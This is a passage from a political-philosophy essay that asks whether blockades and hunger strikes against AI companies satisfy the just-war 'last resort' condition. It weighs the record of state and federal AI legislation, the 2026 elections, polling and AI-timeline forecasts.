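3. The one account that avoids this result tells states to choose the less harmful policy, which proportionality, properly understood, already requires.
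4. Therefore last resort is either wrong or redundant.

To support the first premise, Aloyo imagines economic sanctions that would kill twice as many innocent people as a war with the same chance of success. He also supposes that negotiations during the 1994 Rwandan genocide had a reasonable chance of ending the killing but would have taken two weeks. He thinks it would have been wrong to wait if armed intervention would have killed half as many people as would have died during the talks.

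Only part of this applies to protest. Unlike sanctions, a petition or a permitted march cannot kill people, so lawful campaigning is hardly ever the more harmful choice in itself. But if the danger from AI grows while campaigners write letters, the delay required by the sequence reading could lead to deaths, and how many depends on how soon the danger arrives.

Walzer would keep the last resort test because wars bring horrors that nobody can predict. Aloyo answers that people should include this uncertainty in their estimates of success and proportionality. That is a good answer if the people making the estimates are impartial. Protesters who expect to be killed by AI are judging their own cause, and they may assume too readily that lawful means are hopeless. Trying those means first would give them evidence independent of their convictions.

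The charge of redundancy is less serious, since protesters would have to make the same comparison under another name. But the names are still worth keeping separate. Uniacke, replying to a similar proposal by Uwe Steinhoff, argues that necessity mainly requires predicting what will work, while proportionality requires judging comparative value. Two people could agree about how bad extinction would be and still disagree about whether a sit-in influences legislators more than a march does.

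Parkin accepts last resort and argues that it is harder to satisfy than most theorists suppose. The more effective the peaceful alternatives to a war are, the stronger the need for the war must be. He cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that nonviolent resistance campaigns averaged more than 200,000 members and violent ones about 50,000. He also insists that a state has not properly explored an alternative until it has put serious thought, effort and money into it.

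The membership figures do not show that sit-ins work better than lawful campaigning, but Parkin's reasoning about effort does apply to protesters. A group that has sent a few letters and received no reply cannot conclude that lobbying fails. But activists do not have a state's budget, and no small group could pass the last-resort test if it had to fund every alternative fully before acting. It would be fairer to require them to put as much work into lawful campaigning as they are prepared to put into the blockade.

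### King's steps and Delmas's objection

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963) that a nonviolent campaign has four steps: collecting the facts to find out whether injustice exists, negotiation, self-purification and direct action. In Birmingham, Alabama, merchants had promised in 1962 to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and local black leaders had agreed to halt demonstrations. Most of the signs stayed up, and the few that came down soon returned. The campaigners then held workshops in which they asked themselves whether they could accept blows without retaliating. They also postponed their protests until after a mayoral election and its run-off.

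King's steps require less than the sequence reading does. A movement must negotiate in good faith, but it need not lose in every court and legislature first. King also saw direct action as a way to bring about negotiation, by creating a crisis that a community could no longer ignore. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike partly fits this pattern, since one of his demands was a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive. A campaign of barricades meant to make AI development physically impossible does not fit the pattern, because the campaign could succeed without anyone agreeing to anything.

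A more basic objection is that protesters should not have to try legal means before breaking the law. Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, argues that principled lawbreaking is acceptable under most real-world conditions, including in legitimate democracies, and that it is sometimes a duty. She derives this from principles that philosophers commonly use to defend obedience to the law, including fairness and the "Samaritan duty", roughly the duty to help people in peril. If one principle can support both obeying and disobeying, there is no general reason to put disobedience last, because breaking the law may be the better way to do what the principle requires.

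Her opening example is the Freedom Riders, who rode integrated buses through the American South in 1961. A lawful challenge had already won a Supreme Court ruling against segregation on interstate buses in 1946, but southern authorities ignored it. The federal government enforced the ruling only after the riders defied segregation, mobs beat them, and police jailed hundreds of them.

Delmas's argument challenges the part of the last-resort requirement that rests on respect for law. It does not justify needless harm, so a defender of AI blockades could accept it and still have to explain why protesting on the sidewalk would not have worked as well as blocking the doorway.

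### What a claim of last resort must specify

The first thing to settle is the aim, or, as Uniacke puts it, "Necessary to/for what?" If protesters want publicity, the alternatives include a press conference and a permitted march. If they define their aim as closing one entrance for an afternoon, only a blockade will achieve it, but any act becomes necessary when its aim is described so narrowly. The aim has to be the good that is supposed to justify the harm, such as a lower chance of catastrophe.

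The protesters must say which alternatives they have compared with the act. The alternatives include milder forms of the same protest, lobbying, lawsuits and elections, as well as combinations of these, since a group can both lobby and march. Courts may consider different alternatives when a defendant claims that no lawful one existed.

It also matters who has tried the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Rawls as counting attempts by other people, so Stop AI need not repeat every meeting that ControlAI has held. But if Stop AI relies on the failures of lawful campaigners, it must also count their successes on AI, which are on record. Access to lawful means also varies. An American can vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI, but a hunger striker in London cannot, even though a catastrophe would kill them both.

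The remaining question is how long to wait. Uniacke describes someone whose driving licence has expired and who is looking after a badly injured person. She has called an ambulance, but it has not come. How long she should wait before driving to the hospital herself depends on how likely the ambulance is to arrive and how much each minute of delay harms the patient. Protesters who say they have waited long enough for governments likewise need to estimate how likely governments are to act and how much harm further delay would do.

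## Whether lawful channels have been exhausted

Campaigners have used lawful channels to pursue two aims. The modest aim is to regulate companies that go on building frontier AI, by making them publish safety plans, admit outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. The maximal aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A temporary pause and a rule requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model both fall in between. By December 2026 campaigners had won several laws that serve the modest aim and none that serves the maximal one. The blockades at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly served the maximal aim.

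### State and European law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) set out the main duties in the three laws.

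| Bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety testing, ability to shut a model down, liability for serious harm |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
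| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is tighter than California's, and Illinois is the first state to require audits. In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But the penalties are light. New York's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. None of the three laws prohibits companies from building more capable systems.

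The European Union has meanwhile postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Those duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay has little bearing on superintelligence. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so European legislators are evidently willing to prohibit a kind of AI outright when the harm is plain.

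### Congress

The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The main bill for the modest aim began as a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A weak version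 that overrode stronger state laws could therefore leave campaigners worse off.

The most ambitious aim reached Congress later. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, describes this as a "reasonable pause". On 3 September Sanders went further, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

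The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also applies the term "superintelligence" to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban might therefore cover AI much less powerful than the protesters fear, which could make the bill harder to pass.

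Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Casar and Sanders bill to ban AI "superintelligence", but Fortune reported that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill still had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about the same danger, said he preferred "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

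### The White House and other governments

President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, yet his administration has intervened in the release of particular models. In June 2026 he issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

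The government can therefore take a frontier model off the market without a new law, even under a president who dislikes regulation. These interventions only begin to meet the maximal aim, because they concerned the release of models that the companies had already built. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how the arrangement works. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about it.

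A lasting halt would need other countries to agree, above all China. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act that same week.

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines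 and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither initiative would halt AI development, and most of the year Guterres proposed still remains.

### The midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and the company has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money does not go to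 elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry helped defeat one advocate of regulation but did not replace him with an opponent of it.

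In the general election on 3 November, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate contest. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million spent by the pro-industry side over the whole cycle, against $44.4 million by safety groups and by "AI populists", who attack the industry's power more broadly. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost. That record is less impressive given the size of the Democratic victory. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network also lost.

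Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since people may care about an issue without it changing their vote. A vote against a local data centre is also poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, because residents may object to the effect on their electricity bills.

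The election matters more for what the new Congress can do. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Hashim expects them to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The morning after the vote, he estimated that they might hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and up to 261 of 435 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Hashim thinks the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign the bill.

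Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrats won, with little consensus among them. Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails and that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

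### Letters, lawsuits and meetings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. That May Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined many scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no specific demands. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government has adopted the prohibition.

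Lawsuits are better suited to harm that has already happened. Families sued Character.AI, which made chatbot companions, over the deaths of children who used them, and the company declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Someone who fears extinction has a harder task, because American federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show an actual or imminent injury, and a judge may well regard superintelligence as too speculative. Litigation can also work against the protesters. In September, chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust suit over company leaders' public support for a slowdown.

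Meetings with lawmakers seem more promising. Connor Leahy, the US executive director of ControlAI, wants governments to criminalise the creation of superintelligence, an aim as ambitious as Stop AI's. Asked what he had told Congress, he said in Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that "the number one bottleneck is awareness". He said most of the people he talks to there have not heard about these issues and are often very concerned. This is one man's impression, and his organisation exists to brief lawmakers. But he has no obvious reason to exaggerate their ignorance after years of trying to reduce it. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed a number of congressional offices equal to about a sixth of the 535 voting members.

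Appeals to the companies have produced mixed results. Amodei did not answer Guido Reichstadter's request for a meeting, and no laboratory has agreed to stop. Yet company leaders have asked governments for more oversight, and some employees have endorsed a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported Sanders's bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### What the public wants

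In every recent poll, most Americans support regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which may help explain why some people look for other ways to be heard.

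Support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligence. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But when the pollsters asked what companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was also that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

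The clearest comparison comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It made them choose between policies in pairs:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

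In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Taken literally, that is the weaker version of the maximal aim, a halt until somebody finds a method of control. Answers to the forced-choice questions suggest that many of those people would accept strict standards as a way to meet that condition. These answers probably also understate opposition to superintelligence, because the proposed ban covered anything more powerful than the systems of June 2026, and a voter could want better chatbots but not superintelligence.

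### The case that lawful channels have failed

The activists' case is strongest when they present these events as a sequence. Since 2023, many leading AI scientists and the heads of the companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction, yet the companies have kept building it. California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state hold the companies responsible for catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that followed took years and mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. The first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.

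The industry has also spent heavily to keep the laws weak. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs with money from OpenAI and venture-capital figures trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bores lost after such a campaign. Whether or not the money caused the defeat, other legislators may conclude that regulating AI is politically dangerous. Spending on the other side offers Stop AI little comfort, because Public First has significant backing from Anthropic and wants safeguards for frontier AI, not an end to it.

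The protesters can add that the people with the power to stop the laboratories have reasons not to. A company that stopped alone would lose money to its rivals, and Trump treats superintelligence as something America must build before China does. If Democrats pass a strong law in 2027, it will probably regulate how to build powerful AI safely. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would see such a law as permission to cause a catastrophe.

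### The case that campaigners have barely begun

Most of that evidence shows that lawful campaigners have not yet succeeded, and people can fail for a long time before they exhaust their options. Politicians in the minority introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence only in September 2026, and six weeks later voters threw out the majority that opposed them. Nobody can know how the new Congress would treat such a bill until it sits. Support is also spreading beyond the left. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a September conference on AI that brought together Sanders and Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

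Industry money has also failed to produce the result it was meant to. The pro-industry side spent less than its opponents and lost its one competitive general-election race, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meanwhile, campaigners went from a veto in California to laws in three states in less than two years, which shows that the movement is not losing by lawful means.

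Leahy's remark is stronger evidence than any of this against the claim that lawful channels have been exhausted. Representatives who have never heard of the danger have not refused to act on it, and if they become very concerned after a single conversation, they are not immovable or apathetic, in Rawls's terms.

Activists can reasonably reply that if most of Congress still has not heard the message after three years of open letters, hearings and marches, perhaps polite methods cannot get its attention and a blockade might. The claim that blockades attract the right kind of attention needs separate evidence. But activists who make this argument also concede that the obstacle is ignorance, which a constituent can reduce by meeting with a lawmaker. This depends on lawmakers agreeing to meet, and ControlAI's record suggests that many do.

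### What each reading of last resort yields

Somebody who chained a door to obtain audits or incident reports would fail the last-resort test on both readings, because lawful channels for this modest aim have not been exhausted. The sequence reading permits disruption only after lawful means have failed, and here they have repeatedly succeeded. The comparison reading leads to the same conclusion, because lobbying for a federal safety law has a better chance in December 2026 than at any time before.

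The maximal aim is harder to judge. On the sequence reading, a lenient reader could say that campaigners have done enough, because they have tried nearly every kind of channel (letters, marches, briefings, appeals to companies and a bill in Congress) and none has produced a halt. But some of the most important attempts are unfinished, since the bill is only three months old and Leahy's colleagues have yet to reach most of Congress. The polls and the election are also not evidence that further appeals would be fruitless.

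On the comparison reading, the bill's prospects matter more than its age, and they are poor. Trump would probably veto a ban, most voters prefer standards, and a national ban would leave China free to continue. But these poor odds do not show that disruption is necessary, because a blockade has to influence the same president, voters and foreign governments. The protesters need evidence that a hundred people blockading Anthropic would raise the chance of a halt more than the same people would by spending the afternoon lobbying. If they have it, the blockade may be permissible on the comparison reading even though lawful channels remain open.

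The answer also depends on when the protest happened. The people who chained OpenAI's door in February 2025 acted five months after Newsom's veto, before any of the three state laws existed. They had little reason to expect much from legislators, which strengthens their case on the comparison reading. Their case is weaker on the sequence reading because they were further from having tried every lawful channel, since no prominent American politician had yet proposed a ban.

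The people who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026 had a longer history of trying lawful channels, but they acted 16 days after an election. The winners had promised to inspect AI companies, not close them, and would have to share power with a president who wanted AI development to go faster. If the protesters wanted inspections, they should have written to the winners first. If they wanted closure, a letter would still have been worth sending, but they had much less reason to think it would be enough.

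## Whether short timelines relax the test

A letter to a new member of Congress is of little use if the danger arrives before Congress can act on it. Many of the protesters have short timelines, meaning that they believe AI able to cause a catastrophe will arrive within a few years. Their argument from urgency runs:

1. Dangerous AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Lawful reform takes longer than that.
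3. A means that cannot work in time is no real alternative.
4. Disruption can work in time.
5. So disruption may begin now.

Activists make most of these points themselves. In an April 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) wrote that "the danger might well be imminent". When Guido Reichstadter ended his 2025 fast, he blamed "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the AI race, according to UnHerd. The same article quotes Stop AI's website for the fourth premise, that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. In its proposal, Stop AI concludes that activists must do everything short of violence to stop AI now, because they can tolerate being wrong about long timelines but "can not be wrong on short timelines". It adds that "there is no turning off a superintelligence", so a law passed afterwards would be useless.

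Some blockaders doubt the most extreme version of the first premise. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written by an organiser, says that "AGI in a year" makes no sense, but tells anyone who believes it that "it is time to act". Accepting the premise also doesn't commit anyone to blockades. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* tells volunteers to say that "we may have less than a decade", but PauseAI forbids them to break the law.

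### When dangerous AI might arrive

Broad surveys still give distant dates for artificial general intelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

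Those dates are somewhat reassuring, but AI might become dangerous by automating AI research long before it can do every desk job. The panel's short-range forecasts were also cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

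The companies expect to move faster. According to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although the press reported that it had already met it. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. She thinks Anthropic has already met it.

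Leaders of AI laboratories have a mixed record of predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Stop AI's proposal quotes Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, predicting in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "next year". It also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman naming artificial general intelligence in November 2024 as something he was excited about for 2025. Artificial general intelligence did not arrive that year. Altman's earlier estimate of "less than a decade", from October 2023, could still prove right.

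Several well-known forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration they now infer had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

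Others disagree about how far to move:

- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
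- Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it somewhat less likely than not that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

The November forecasts warrant caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters have also changed direction before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) describes people moving their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved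 from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier.

The first premise is only that dangerous AI *may* arrive within a few years. The evidence as of December 2026 makes this reasonable to believe, but does not show that dangerous AI probably will arrive that soon.

### How long lawful reform takes

The second premise depends on which reform the protesters want. Recent AI laws have taken between one year and almost seven to go from proposal to force:

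| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Main duties apply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| AI Act, European Union (high-risk systems) | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |

California's figure is a little low, because the state took almost two years if we count from February 2024, when a state senator introduced the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, even New York's law will have been in force for less than a year when that happens.

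None of these laws advances the maximal aim of a ban on superintelligence, and Donald Trump can veto a federal ban until January 2029. For this aim, the second premise is probably true if the forecasters with the shortest timelines are right, but much less convincing if Erdil or the expert panel is right.

Governments can also act without passing a law. The Commerce Department used powers it already had to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Legislatures can move quickly too. The European Union took about eight months to propose and enact the amendment that postponed its high-risk rules. The speed of reform depends partly on how alarmed officials are, and the evidence that has alarmed forecasters might alarm officials as well. News that shortens estimates of the time left might therefore also shorten the time that reform needs.

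The forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, as both Christiano and Lifland and colleagues state. A lawful measure short of a ban, such as an order delaying one generation of models, could therefore give slower reforms more time.

### Alternatives that come too late

Few philosophers would object to the third premise, since last resort concerns only alternatives with a reasonable chance of working. Larry May, a defender of last resort whom Aloyo quotes, requires the least violent of the equally effective means, "time permitting".

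Aloyo adds that waiting can make things worse. In his example, states impose sanctions on a hostile leader instead of going to war. The sanctions fail, and the leader has meanwhile built up his army, so a later war would harm more innocent people and might no longer have a reasonable chance of success. Protesters similarly fear that if AI systems begin designing their successors while legislators are still holding hearings, it may be too late for a protest to achieve anything.

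But the premise is about methods that *cannot* work in time, and a forecast rarely shows that. If there is a 60% chance that the danger will arrive before a lawful campaign can succeed, there is still a 40% chance that the campaign has enough time. It therefore remains an alternative, though with lower odds of success, and protesters have to compare those odds with the odds that disruption would succeed by the same deadline.

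### Whether disruption is any faster

Disruption could work directly, by making AI development impossible, or indirectly, by changing what governments and companies do. Stop AI has hoped to achieve the direct effect through repeated barricades. But police began making arrests about two and a half hours after protesters blocked Anthropic's doors in November, and computers can keep training a model while staff are shut out of the building.

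Disruption that works indirectly mostly depends on persuading the same lawmakers, president and foreign governments that lawful campaigners have to persuade. A short deadline therefore makes such disruption less likely to succeed for the same reason it does lobbying.

Stop AI's own plan would take a long time. It intends to bring 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, and only then to help the people of China and Russia resist their governments. To grow from the 100 or so people who gathered outside Anthropic to 12 million within a year, the movement would have to double about every three weeks. Stop AI's favourite precedent, Just Stop Oil, took more than two years. It began its protests in Britain in early 2022, and the halt to new oil and gas licences came after voters changed the government in July 2024.

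The protesters' best reply is that some decisions don't require legislation. Anthropic could put Elliot Callender's warning on its products in a day, and a governor could issue an executive order within a week. A protest that shocked an executive into acting could therefore work even if very little time remained. But lawful campaigners can ask the same executives for the same things. The fourth premise needs evidence that disruption gets executives to act sooner, or persuades some who would never respond to polite requests.

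### A worked example

Suppose that a lawful campaign for a ban needs four years. Call the chance that it would win, if it had all the time it needed, p. Call the chance that the danger arrives first F. If these are independent, then

chance of winning in time = p × (1 − F).

Suppose p is 10% for the lawful campaign and F is 20%. The campaign then has an 8% chance of winning in time. If new evidence raises F to 60%, that chance halves to 4%.

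That does not yet favour disruption. Suppose the same people could blockade offices instead, with a 9% chance of winning if they had enough time. The result depends on how long they would need. If a blockade would bring reform forward to two years from now, what matters is the chance that the danger arrives before then. Assume this chance is 5% on the first forecast and 30% on the second.

| Campaign | Time needed | Wins in time, first forecast | Wins in time, second forecast |
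|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 4 years | 8% | 4% |
| Disruptive, no faster | 4 years | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Disruptive, faster | 2 years | 8.6% | 6.3% |

If disruption takes as long as lobbying, the shorter deadline halves both routes' chances of success and lobbying stays ahead. If disruption brings reform forward by two years, the shorter deadline widens its lead over lobbying from about half a percentage point to more than two, which relaxes the last-resort test. The faster disruptive campaign needs a p of at least 8.4% to match the lawful one on the first forecast, but only 5.7% on the second. It would need a somewhat higher p to make up for the extra harm it causes.

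Very short timelines can take this advantage away, because the danger may arrive before even a fast reform does. Suppose that almost all of the 60% falls early, so that the chance of danger within two years is 55%. The faster campaign then has only a 4.05% chance of winning in time, barely more than the lawful one.

The example also casts doubt on Stop AI's claim that activists lose little by acting too soon. The group says that if five years pass without artificial general intelligence, "that is fine". But suppose that blockades annoy legislators and cut the lawful campaign's p from 10% to 8%. On the first forecast, where there is probably time for reform, the campaign's chance of winning in time falls from 8% to 6.4%. On the second it falls from 4% to 3.2%, so the loss is larger when the danger is further away. Mowshowitz argues more generally that a plan is not a good one if it assumes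 the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

### Forecasts and imminence

Theorists of war have long argued about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first. Most accept some pre-emptive wars, in which a state strikes because an attack is imminent, and reject preventive wars, in which it strikes because a threat may grow. Michael Walzer's best-known example of justified pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq often call it preventive, because its supporters feared what Saddam Hussein might later do with weapons.

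The strictest standard comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote in 1841 about a British raid on an American steamer. He required the need for self-defence to be so urgent that it left "no moment for deliberation". No blockade of an AI company has met that standard, and one that activists have time to announce in a press release is unlikely to. According to Gazetteer SF, David Krueger told a Stop AI press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". But a gunman intends the threat and can fire at once, whereas the companies do not intend a catastrophe and may not yet be able to cause one.

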